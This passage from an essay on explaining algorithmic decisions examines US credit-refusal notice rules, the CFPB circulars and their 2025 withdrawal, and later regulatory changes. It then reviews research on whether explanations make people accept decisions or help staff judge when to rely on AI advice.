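If the lender compares this person with the average applicant, income is the main reason for the refusal, and the notice might start with the checklist phrase "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". If the lender compares them with the applicant who only just passed, the debt ratio becomes the main reason, ahead of income. Time in the job is third on the first list of reasons but is not on the second, because both people have been in their jobs for eight months.

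Earlier, when the lender's average applicant had spent 48 months in their job, the main reason for the refusal was the applicant's short time in the job. The main reason can therefore change when the lender's other applicants change, even if the formula, the threshold and the refused applicant stay the same.

The applicant was 11 points short. An income 2,000 euros higher and a debt ratio 7 percentage points lower would have added exactly 11 points and matched the person who just passed. Matching the average applicant's income would have added 20 points, far more than needed, so a comparison near the threshold better shows an applicant what to change. But there are many ways to pass. A person with an income of 36,000 euros, a debt ratio of 46 percent and 8 months in the job also scores exactly 30, and compared with that person, the refused applicant falls short only on income. An average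 over everyone near the threshold depends less on which person the lender picks.

Applicants cannot tell which comparison the lender used, because the sample forms have no space for it. The checklist phrases also omit figures, so "excessive obligations in relation to income" could mean that the debt ratio was one point or thirty points too high. The commentary forbids lenders to leave out a principal reason, but the comparison determines which reasons are principal. A lender that wanted to withhold a reason could choose a comparison that ranks it lower and still follow the commentary, which weakens a rule meant to deter discrimination.

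The Fair Credit Reporting Act has a similar gap. It requires key factors to be listed in order of their effect on the score, but does not specify the starting point needed to measure that effect.

### What complex models changed

A neural network does not award points feature by feature, so the lender can no longer read each feature's contribution from a table. It has to use a post-hoc attribution method instead, and different methods can rank the same model's features differently. The lender must still choose what to compare the applicant with, because methods such as SHAP also measure contributions from a baseline.

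Scores that depend on combinations of features are also hard to explain with a checklist of single features. If the lender gives extra points for a high income together with a long time in the job, the checklist has no box for failing to earn those points.

Lenders also began to use data outside the application and credit file, such as where people shop. The CFPB cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they spent money at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A borrower would be unlikely to guess such a reason, and the standard checklist did not include it.

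In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB concluded that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. Lenders were therefore not allowed to refuse people credit using a model if they could not give accurate reasons for its refusals. In a footnote, the CFPB warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check their accuracy, which may be impossible for some models. This warning is close to Rudin's objection to explaining complex models with simpler ones, but the CFPB did not require interpretable models.

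A second circular, released in September 2023, dealt with the wording of notices. The CFPB gave the example of an algorithm that refuses someone because of their profession. Even if the lender believes that the profession predicts low future earnings, stating "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably not satisfy the law, because the algorithm used the profession. Similarly, a lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to say more than "purchasing history", and might have to name the type of shop, its location or the goods bought.

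The 2023 circular sets strict requirements for how lenders describe a principal reason, but it does not explain how to find one in a complex model or which comparison to use. Two lenders with the same model could follow it carefully and still send the same applicant different reasons. The circular also does not decide whether a lender may count someone's profession against them, which it treats as a matter for discrimination law and other rules.

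### What remains binding after the circulars' withdrawal

The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with a circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group for low-income consumers, counted 67 guidance documents withdrawn that day (NCLC (2025)).

In its Federal Register notice (2025), the CFPB gives the same three reasons for withdrawing all the documents. It now wants to issue guidance only where it is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, it needs less guidance because it is cutting back its enforcement, and it does not think that anyone has relied on the documents in a way that would justify keeping them. The CFPB does not argue in the notice that either circular on credit refusals misread the law. It describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but the *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*,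 kept by the law firm Morgan Lewis, still listed both circulars as withdrawn on 2 April 2026.

The circulars had set out how the CFPB read the existing law, without creating any legal duties. The 2023 one stated that CFPB circulars impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The duty to give specific reasons is in the Act, which only Congress can change. Regulation B and its commentary add more detailed requirements. The reasons must be accurate, the lender cannot simply tick the nearest box, and it must name a factor even if the applicant will not see its relevance.

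Lenders have gained some room to argue about how those requirements apply. A lender might now argue that "insufficient projected income" is specific enough for an applicant refused because of their profession. It would find it harder to argue that a complex model excuses it from giving reasons at all, because the Act contains no exception for technology. Borrowers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court, and NCLC has published advice on how to do so.

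The larger change is in enforcement. The CFPB announced in the Federal Register that it would limit its enforcement to what statutes require, and Morgan Lewis reports that the agency has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025. State attorneys general, bank regulators and the Federal Trade Commission share some of its powers, and borrowers can sue under the Act. But a borrower who receives a false but plausible reason is unlikely to sue, because only someone with access to the model, such as a regulator's examiner, could easily find out that the reason was false.

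### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B's rules on disparate impact, statements that discourage people from applying for credit, and special credit programmes for groups that lenders have underserved. The changes took effect on 21 July. They did not alter the notice of reasons, but the change on disparate impact affects what the notice can achieve.

Women who apply to the lender might, on average, have spent less time in their current jobs because more of them have taken time off to care for children. As in hiring, a truthful notice to each refused woman would not reveal this pattern. Under the old Regulation B, the women could have used the pattern to challenge the lender's use of time in the current job, and the lender would have needed a legitimate business reason for using it. The commentary included a specific warning that neutral factors in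 credit scoring systems were open to this kind of challenge.

The amended Regulation B states that the Act does not allow claims based on the effects of a lender's practices. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the CFPB had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The CFPB bases its reading on the wording of the Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics without mentioning effects. It also points out that the Federal Reserve relied only on committee reports when it allowed these claims in the 1970s.

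Those reports do support the older view. The 1976 Senate report, which also explains the duty to give reasons, says that courts and agencies are free to look at the effects of a lender's practices. The committee evidently did not expect the reasons given to individual applicants to expose all discrimination. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under the laws on employment and housing but has never decided whether the law on credit allows them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation.

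A separate rule reduces the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans (KPMG, 2026). Outsiders will therefore have fewer records to search for patterns that a single notice cannot reveal.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued in a federal court in that state over the three changes. The National Consumer Law Center, which is representing the plaintiffs together with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). A victory would restore the old rules on disparate impact but would not affect the duty to give reasons, which the amendments did not change.

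### Rent records and the Federal Reserve's warning

In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions, according to *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the payments news site PYMNTS. A proxy is a feature that stands in for something else, as time in the job partly stood in for sex in the example above. A notice can accurately list the proxy as a reason for refusal without showing what it stands for.

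The article adds that a borrower's rights depend on how the lender obtained the rent history. If it came from a consumer report that contributed to the refusal, the lender must identify the company that supplied it, so the borrower knows where to look for a mistake. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to state the principal reasons for the refusal wherever the record came from.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's top regulator, had put more weight on the benefits in July. She argued that AI can expand access to credit and that banks should decide for themselves how best to use it, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman*. Both officials' points may be right. A lender that considers rent records could approve someone with no credit history because they paid on time, but refuse someone else because of a gap in their record.

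### Colorado's requirement to show the data

In 2024, Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in important decisions. An amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose that they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies.

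The Colorado disclosure would fill a gap in the federal notice. Suppose the refused applicant's debt ratio was really 33 and someone typed 45 by mistake. The correct score would have been 60 − 33 + 4 = 31, enough for approval. A federal notice might say only "excessive obligations in relation to income", and an applicant with some debts could easily believe it. The Colorado disclosure would show the 45. A list of data alone, however, would leave a borrower in the same position as Glenn Rodríguez, who could see the answers on his COMPAS form but not whether the wrong one had mattered. With both documents, the borrower would know what the lender had recorded and which records to check first, which becomes important when a model uses hundreds of features.

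Colorado's Department of Law has also adopted rules under the amended law, as PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December. The rules cover loan servicing and debt collection, so banks will have to consider automated decisions about existing borrowers as well as new applicants. They specify when a company may decline a customer's request for human review. Regulation B, by contrast, requires a lender to give reasons for a refusal but not to reconsider it.

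## Whether reasons make people accept a decision

Giving reasons for a refusal may make applicants more willing to accept it, an effect the Senate committee did not mention in 1976. Companies and governments that score people hope for that, and acceptance is the first of the five aims on Kasirzadeh's 2019 list. Psychologists had studied this effect in courts and workplaces for decades before software started making the decisions.

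### Why reasons might help

The idea that reasons make people accept a decision comes from research on procedural justice, the fairness of the steps that lead to a decision. Stoyanovich, Van Bavel and West (2020) summarize the main finding in *The imperative of interpretable machines*: people will accept an outcome that does not benefit them as long as they see the process as fair. They report evidence for this in hiring, legal disputes and attitudes to the police.

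Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, describe how a candid and thorough explanation helps people judge the process. People who judge it fair are more likely to think the outcome was deserved.

On this account, reasons help people to assess a process, which can raise or lower their opinion of it. If the imaginary lender tells a refused applicant that she lost 20 points for her short time in the job, and she had changed jobs to look after a child, she may think less of the lender than if it had told her nothing.

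Binns and colleagues asked people about decisions made by software and found a correlation of 0.69 between how fair they rated the process and how far they thought the person deserved the outcome. An earlier review of 45 studies of organizations had found a correlation of 0.48. But a correlation does not show which judgement comes first, and people who dislike an outcome may call the process unfair for that reason. An explanation is supposed to help people understand the process, but understanding correlated less strongly with fairness (0.40) and with deserving the outcome (0.36).

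### Four explanations of the same refusal

Binns and colleagues showed people in Britain invented cases in which a computer model had, for example, refused someone a loan or a promotion. In one case an insurer denied its cheapest rate to Sarah, a 35-year-old driver. The researchers compared four styles of explanation:

- A feature attribution used plus and minus signs to show how much each factor raised or lowered her predicted chance of an accident.
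- A counterfactual told her that she would have qualified if she had done 10 per cent or less of her driving at night, or had driven 700 miles a month or less.
- A similar case described Claire, an earlier customer with much the same record, who had an accident the following year.
- Group statistics told her, for instance, that 29 per cent of female drivers had qualified.

In the first online experiment, 325 people saw either one style of explanation throughout or no explanation. The style made little difference to how fair they found the decisions, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings of the loan process and about 6 per cent in ratings of whether the model used appropriate factors. The published tests compare the four styles only with one another, so they do not show whether any of them made the decisions seem fairer than no explanation did.

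In the second experiment, 65 people each saw all four styles of explanation applied to the same person. Style affected more of the ratings than in the first experiment, but where it had an effect it accounted for only 4 to 8 per cent of the variation. Explanations that cited a similar case were rated worst, most consistently when compared with counterfactual ones. Someone who receives a single refusal letter sees only one style, like the people in the first experiment, for whom style hardly mattered.

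Interviews with 19 other people suggest why the similar case was unpopular. One participant objected that a new employee might do well even though a similar one had done badly. Another complained that the software was "reducing a human being to a percentage", much as Loomis had objected to a sentence based on group data. The similar case may show most plainly how a statistical model works, since it shows one customer being treated worse because of what another did. If so, a decision-maker that wants people to accept its decisions has a motive to choose a less revealing style of explanation.

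Several interviewees approved of counterfactual explanations because the explanations showed people how they might succeed next time. But all the cases were hypothetical, and nobody in the study had been refused a loan or could appeal.

### What people say they want, and what they would give up for it

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how important it was that people could understand an AI system's decisions. Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68 across a wide range of uses. In both countries, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

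Those uses differed in many ways besides the stakes. The researchers therefore asked 84 people to rate how important an explanation was in different versions of the same five decisions, which included hiring and allocating vaccines. High stakes raised the rating by 0.85 points, and scarcity of what people were competing for raised it by 0.49.

Participants gave different answers when more explanation meant less accuracy. Two further studies used a slider that ran from a completely accurate but unexplainable system to a completely explainable but inaccurate one. On average, people preferred accuracy, and they leaned further towards it when stakes were high or resources scarce, the same conditions that had made explanations seem more important.

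The larger of the two slider studies, with 1,344 Americans, found very small effects of stakes and scarcity (0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations). The overall preference for accuracy was also modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so opinions varied widely. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. The slider also made people trade accuracy against interpretability, a choice lenders and courts would seldom face if Rudin is right that interpretable models usually lose little accuracy on tables of meaningful features.

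People may also answer differently when they imagine that the decision is about them. For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues, 2020), researchers from Google, the market research firm Ipsos and elsewhere held five three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants discussed stroke diagnosis, job screening, credit scoring and police work, and chose between systems that traded accuracy against explanation, appeal or oversight.

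Participants often put accuracy and speed first when the decision concerned strokes. One Finn remarked that a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket". For decisions about jobs and credit, many wanted to know how to improve or what to challenge. A British participant suggested that an employer would want accuracy and an applicant would want an explanation, and others in the room agreed. Some compared a system that was right 95 per cent of the time to a game of poker, because they pictured themselves among the 5 per cent it got wrong. A German participant feared that if every employer used the same system, someone it rejected could send a thousand applications and fail each time.

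Woodruff and colleagues cite a similar result from British citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence for several days before giving a view. The jurors ranked accuracy above explanation in healthcare, but not in the other situations they considered. Averaging over several kinds of decision, as the slider studies did, can hide this difference.

Some workshop participants cared more about what an explanation might lead to than about the explanation itself. One American did not expect to understand the reasons for a credit score and chose the most accurate system, as long as they could appeal and discuss the score with someone. Others wanted what Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability, the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond its rules. Someone whose credit score is poor because of large medical bills from a child's accident may accept that the lender applied its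 formula correctly and still want an exception. Some people valued the inconsistency of human staff, because a second call might get them a better answer.

### What people ask when they can choose the questions

Surveys measure attitudes to the explanations their designers thought of. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) instead let 24 people ask their own questions. Half asked about a scoring system that Austria's public employment service had commissioned to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work, but never put into live use. The other half asked about a wristband that detects when an older person falls. Each participant asked questions for 15 minutes, then for another 15 with a list of typical questions about AI, and then voted on whether to adopt the system.

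Participants asked 388 questions. Of these, 187 were about the system's features, errors and workings, though many of the technical ones came up only after participants had seen the list. Another 89 were about how people would use the system, 69 about its background and 43 about the data. Feature attributions and counterfactuals do not explain why anyone wanted to introduce the system, which participants asked 18 times, mostly about the job-seeker scores.

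The answers did not reliably persuade people. One employment counsellor learned that a feature called "regional labour market" also stood in for where a job-seeker lived, called this "quite discriminatory", and voted against the system. Participants voted six to five against the job-seeker scores, with one declining to vote, and eleven to one for the wristband. Nine people became more confident in their decision after hearing the answers, but most did not report understanding the system any better, so confidence is a poor sign that an explanation has informed anyone.

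### Reassuring job applicants

In four studies, *Applicants' Fairness Perceptions of Algorithm-Driven Hiring Procedures* found that people playing the part of job applicants rated hiring decisions made by an algorithm as less fair than those made by a person, whether or not an algorithm assisted that person. They did so even when the outcome favoured them, so disappointment cannot be the whole reason.

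Explanations may make automated decisions seem fairer. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites earlier research which found that explanations significantly narrow the gap in perceived fairness between automated and human decisions, although too much information can overload people. *Rejected by an AI?* (2025), a University of Graz study, notes that applicants may see selection as fairer when they receive an explanation.

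What the employer says matters too. In a mock application exercise with nearly 250 people, participants did not believe assurances that the AI was unbiased, according to the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*. The researchers warn that such assurances might even cause resentment. But in an experiment reported by Northeastern University, applicants thought better of an algorithm when they learned it was "blind" to gender, race or age. People may find a specific rule more credible than a general assurance.

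An applicant cannot check either statement, and the more persuasive one can mislead. An employer could truthfully describe a program as blind to gender even if it marked down graduates of women's colleges, as Amazon's did. Applicants might then accept the program's decisions when they should not.

Most of this research relies on what people say about fairness. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026), a study of AI interviewers with different appearances, points out that such self-reports reveal little about how applicants' judgements develop during a live interaction. They also don't show whether a real applicant would apply again, complain or sue.

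### Reasons with nothing in them

If people accept decisions because of what an explanation tells them, an explanation without content should not work. The classic test took place at a university photocopier. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, had researchers ask people to let them copy first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. Silicon Canals gives the results for the 120 people they approached:

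| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| Empty | 93% | 24% |
| Being in a rush | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was big. A refused loan matters more than a wait at a photocopier, so the results for the big favour are probably the better guide to how applicants would react. *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), a partial replication, found in a first study of 82 people that agreement depended on the kind of reason the researchers gave, which suggests that people were listening to the content.

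Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested empty explanations in a mock diet app. They asked 30 people with a background in computing to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad, but the app still recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw real ones, and one saw empty ones. For example, an empty explanation said the app needed certain details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Typical trust ratings were similar for real and empty explanations, and mostly higher than with none. Four of the ten people in each explanation group chose the salad, compared with nobody in the group without explanations. If explanations had no effect, a difference this large between two groups of ten would still arise by chance about nine times in a hundred.

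A larger experiment gave less support to the idea that any reason is better than none. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, taught 189 Americans to choose the best age to start claiming a state pension. After each practice case, one group read a real explanation, such as that a person with a long life ahead should claim later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read an empty explanation, which said only that claiming at 70 would produce the most benefits, and a third read none. The first two groups were equally satisfied with the AI assistant, but people who read empty explanations were no more satisfied with their practice than people who read none. In the test that followed, people who had read real explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those who had read empty ones and 2.9 for those who had read none.

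Other results are mixed. Shymanski and colleagues cite one experiment in which empty explanations increased trust when people thought the explanations came from a human, but not from a machine. In another experiment they cite, empty explanations made people much more likely to agree with an AI classifier. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports that explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. Empty reasons can therefore raise acceptance, but they don't do so reliably.

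American lenders are not allowed to explain a decision just by saying that an applicant's score was too low, but other organizations can be vaguer. Nussberger and colleagues recall that when a Covid-19 vaccine plan put administrators ahead of frontline health workers, officials blamed a "very complex algorithm". The algorithm turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

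### From acceptance to legitimacy

A scoring system is legitimate if the decision-maker is entitled to use it. The studies of empty reasons weaken the argument that a system is legitimate because people accept it once they have heard the reasons. If applicants would accept a refusal equally well with a real reason or an empty one, their acceptance is not evidence about the lender's formula. A fall in acceptance can also mean that an explanation has worked, as when the Austrian counsellor turned against the job-seeker scores after learning something true about them.

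Acceptance would be better evidence if people were less likely to accept decisions made by a bad process. Researchers could test this by explaining both a sound scoring system and a flawed one, and checking whether people object more to the flawed one. Eiband and colleagues propose comparing real explanations with empty ones as well as with none, which would be a useful first step. If an experiment compares an explanation only with no explanation, researchers cannot tell whether people responded to its content or just to being given a reason.

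Even so, institutions have good grounds for wanting people to accept their decisions. Stoyanovich and colleagues argue that people who distrust algorithms may miss out on their benefits. Some institutions also depend on what people are willing to tell them. Another counsellor in the study by Schmude and colleagues said that some job-seekers open up only in the second, third or fourth conversation. If job-seekers distrust an employment service, it will learn less about them and may help them less.

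This is a reason to earn trust, but it does not justify every way of getting it. If an agency's scores are badly flawed, a job-seeker who is open with it may end up worse off than one who is wary. Binns and colleagues compare explanations that exploit people's biases to "nudges", which critics call paternalistic because they steer people without persuading them. The machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller has warned that companies might use empty explanations to soothe users. A soothed applicant is less likely to ask for a review, so the institution may never hear about the mistake in its records.

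## Whether explanations help staff judge when to trust a score

Explanations can also reassure staff who use scores. A judge, loan officer or recruiter has to decide whether to follow the software's advice, which will sometimes be wrong. Trust, the second aim on Kasirzadeh's 2019 list, is therefore worth raising only as far as the system's record justifies. An explanation that raises it further will make staff's decisions worse.

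### Following good advice and overriding bad advice

Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Reliance is a behaviour, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. Schöffer (2023), in *On the Interplay of Transparency and Fairness in AI-Informed Decision-Making*, notes that time pressure and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a busy loan officer may follow a score without trusting it.

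Two rates describe how well people rely on a system: the share of correct advice they follow, and the share of wrong advice they override. If there are only two options, such as approving or refusing a loan, overriding wrong advice always gives the right answer. It follows that

share of right decisions = a × f + (1 − a) × o

where a is the share of advice that is correct, f is the share of correct advice that people follow, and o is the share of wrong advice that they override.

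Suppose a bank's software gives a loan officer recommendations on 100 applications and gets 70 right. The bank then adds a persuasive explanation to each recommendation.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 56 of 70 (80%) | 63 of 70 (90%) |
| Wrong advice overridden | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| All advice followed | 68 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
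| Right decisions | 74 of 100 | 69 of 100 |

The officer now trusts the software more and overrides good advice seven fewer times, but misses 12 errors that they used to catch. Without explanations the officer did better than the software alone, but with them the officer did slightly worse. If the bank only asked its staff how much they trusted the software, it would consider the explanations a success. The bank could not easily fill in this table for real loans, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

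Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in staff's judgement. Schöffer shows that people who cannot tell good advice from bad still do better by following more of it, as long as the system is right more often than not. In the example, an officer who follows half of the good advice and half of the bad makes 50 right decisions. If an explanation persuades the officer to follow 90 per cent of each, the number rises to 66. On average, such an officer can never beat the software's 70.

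People who override the system too often cannot outperform it either. If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, at most ten overrides in 100 decisions can be correct, so anyone who overrides more than 20 will add more errors than they fix.

Both rates include cases in which the officer would have made the same decision without any advice. To exclude these, researchers often ask people to decide both before and after seeing the advice. In the loan experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, people first judged an application on their own and could then change their answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two narrower measures for this kind of experiment. One is based on how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and the other on how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

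### When people can see how the model works

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who can read a model's weights notice when it makes a mistake. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and number of bathrooms. Most of them also saw a price predicted by a linear model like the imaginary lender's. The model used either two or eight of the facts, and people either saw its weights or did not. All these groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

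People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what their model would predict, and said they were slightly more confident in it than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model were in theirs. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where most people would have done better by accepting its predictions.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States.

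The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, with 800 people, some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model if they saw no warning, but made no significant difference if they did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the apartment.

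A loan officer could make a similar mistake. If a form lists 480 months in the same job for a 25-year-old, the imaginary lender's formula adds 240 points. An officer checking the multiplication might not notice that 480 months is 40 years.

These results complicate Rudin's case for interpretable models, because people saw the model's real weights, so the problem was not an unfaithful explanation. The experiments tested members of the public on one model, and professionals might do better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design the misleading apartment only because they could read the weights, which suggests that an interpretable model is more useful to someone looking for its flaws than to someone working through many cases.

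### Explanations that persuade when the advice is wrong

Earlier experiments had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the recent studies they compared, the AI alone would have done better than people using its advice. In one study, on loan defaults, the AI's help closed about two-thirds of the gap between people's own performance and the AI's. An explanation can produce such a gain just by persuading people to agree with the AI more often.

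Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI got 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions right. Some people saw only its recommendation and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

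On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. This rose to 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer, they were right 88 per cent of the time. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence on any of the three tasks, even when a researcher had written them.

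This overall result combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The arguments for the logic questions supported whichever answer the AI had chosen, so when it was wrong, people read an argument for the wrong answer. On the book reviews, the explanations helped people when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot and made people more cautious.

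Bansal and colleagues also tried less one-sided explanations. When the AI's confidence was low, the explanation highlighted the words that pointed to the other answer as well. People agreed less often with the AI's low-confidence recommendations, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI helped only if they then found the right answer themselves.

### Overriding a system because it looks unfair

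Staff may also override a system because they think it is unfair. Schöffer asked 600 people to decide whether 14 short online biographies belonged to professors or teachers. Recruiters can use software for this kind of sorting when they search for candidates. An AI gave everyone the same advice, which was right for eight of the biographies. It mistook three female professors for teachers and three male teachers for professors.

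One group saw no explanation. For the second, the software highlighted words related to the job, drawn from a list that included "faculty" and "kindergarten". For the third, it highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband".

| | No explanation | Job-related words | Gender-related words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

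The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant. Accepting all the AI's advice would have given 57 per cent accuracy, so people in every group added little or nothing to it. They overrode 52 per cent of the advice when they rated the system least fair, and 31 per cent when they rated it most fair. But as their ratings fell, their overrides of right and wrong advice increased at about the same rate.

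The explanations did change who was affected by the mistakes. Without explanations, people mistook female professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than male professors. Explanations based on gender-related words reduced this gap to 9.7 points, while those based on job-related words widened it. The gap narrowed because people made different mistakes, not because they got better at spotting the AI's errors.

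Schöffer chose difficult biographies and errors that followed stereotypes, so these effects may not be the same size in real recruitment. The fairness ratings are still troubling, because people thought the system was fairer when the highlighted words looked relevant to the job, even though both groups received identical advice, including the same errors about men and women.

### What hundreds of experiments show together

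*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people helped by an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to either comparison.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. In one experiment Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI identified 73 per cent of bird pictures correctly and people identified 81 per cent, but people with the AI's help reached 90 per cent. In the same experiment, people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust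 advice about it. If so, training loan officers to assess applications may do more than explaining a score to help them judge when to trust it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since built AI agents that find and analyse new studies. Their *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. People with AI help did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

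In this analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This may not contradict the 2024 result, because the analysis was exploratory and the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. People would also show such a gain if they simply agreed more often with an AI that performed better than they did. A gain over the better of person and AI would be stronger evidence of appropriate reliance, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar benefit from explanations on that comparison. They found better results on both comparisons when people and the AI handled different parts of a task.

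*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) concludes that the kind of help that works depends on the task. It recommends measuring people's confidence and trust, and also how well they recover from the AI's errors.

### Judges and recruiters

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges in one experiment followed 70 per cent of the recommendations from a pretrial risk score called the PSA. This figure alone does not show whether they relied on the score appropriately. If the recommendations were also right 70 per cent of the time, the judges could have been right in anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on which recommendations they overrode.

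The review also describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. They seem to have found useful facts in the case file that the algorithm did not use. Less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct before trial. An explanation of the score would not have shown either group which facts outside the score were worth considering.

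Explanations may even discourage people from using what they know. In the hiring experiment in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people played hiring managers who screened CVs with help from a large language model. The researchers designed the task so that people were more accurate than the AI if they had knowledge that it lacked, and less accurate otherwise. Seeing the AI's reasoning made people trust it more but use their own knowledge less. This happened even though they made a first decision before seeing the advice, a precaution that seemed to help with the apartment prices.

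How much an explanation raises trust also depends on who reads it. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) showed 410 human resources managers in Germany a recruitment dashboard with and without explanations. The managers' knowledge of AI influenced how helpful and trustworthy they found the explanations. When an employer asks recruiters whether they trust a tool, their answers may therefore reflect their knowledge of AI as much as the quality of the tool.

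### A right to explanation that rests on trust

People subject to these decisions also have to trust someone, usually the company that handles their data. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base a moral right to explanation on this relationship of trust.

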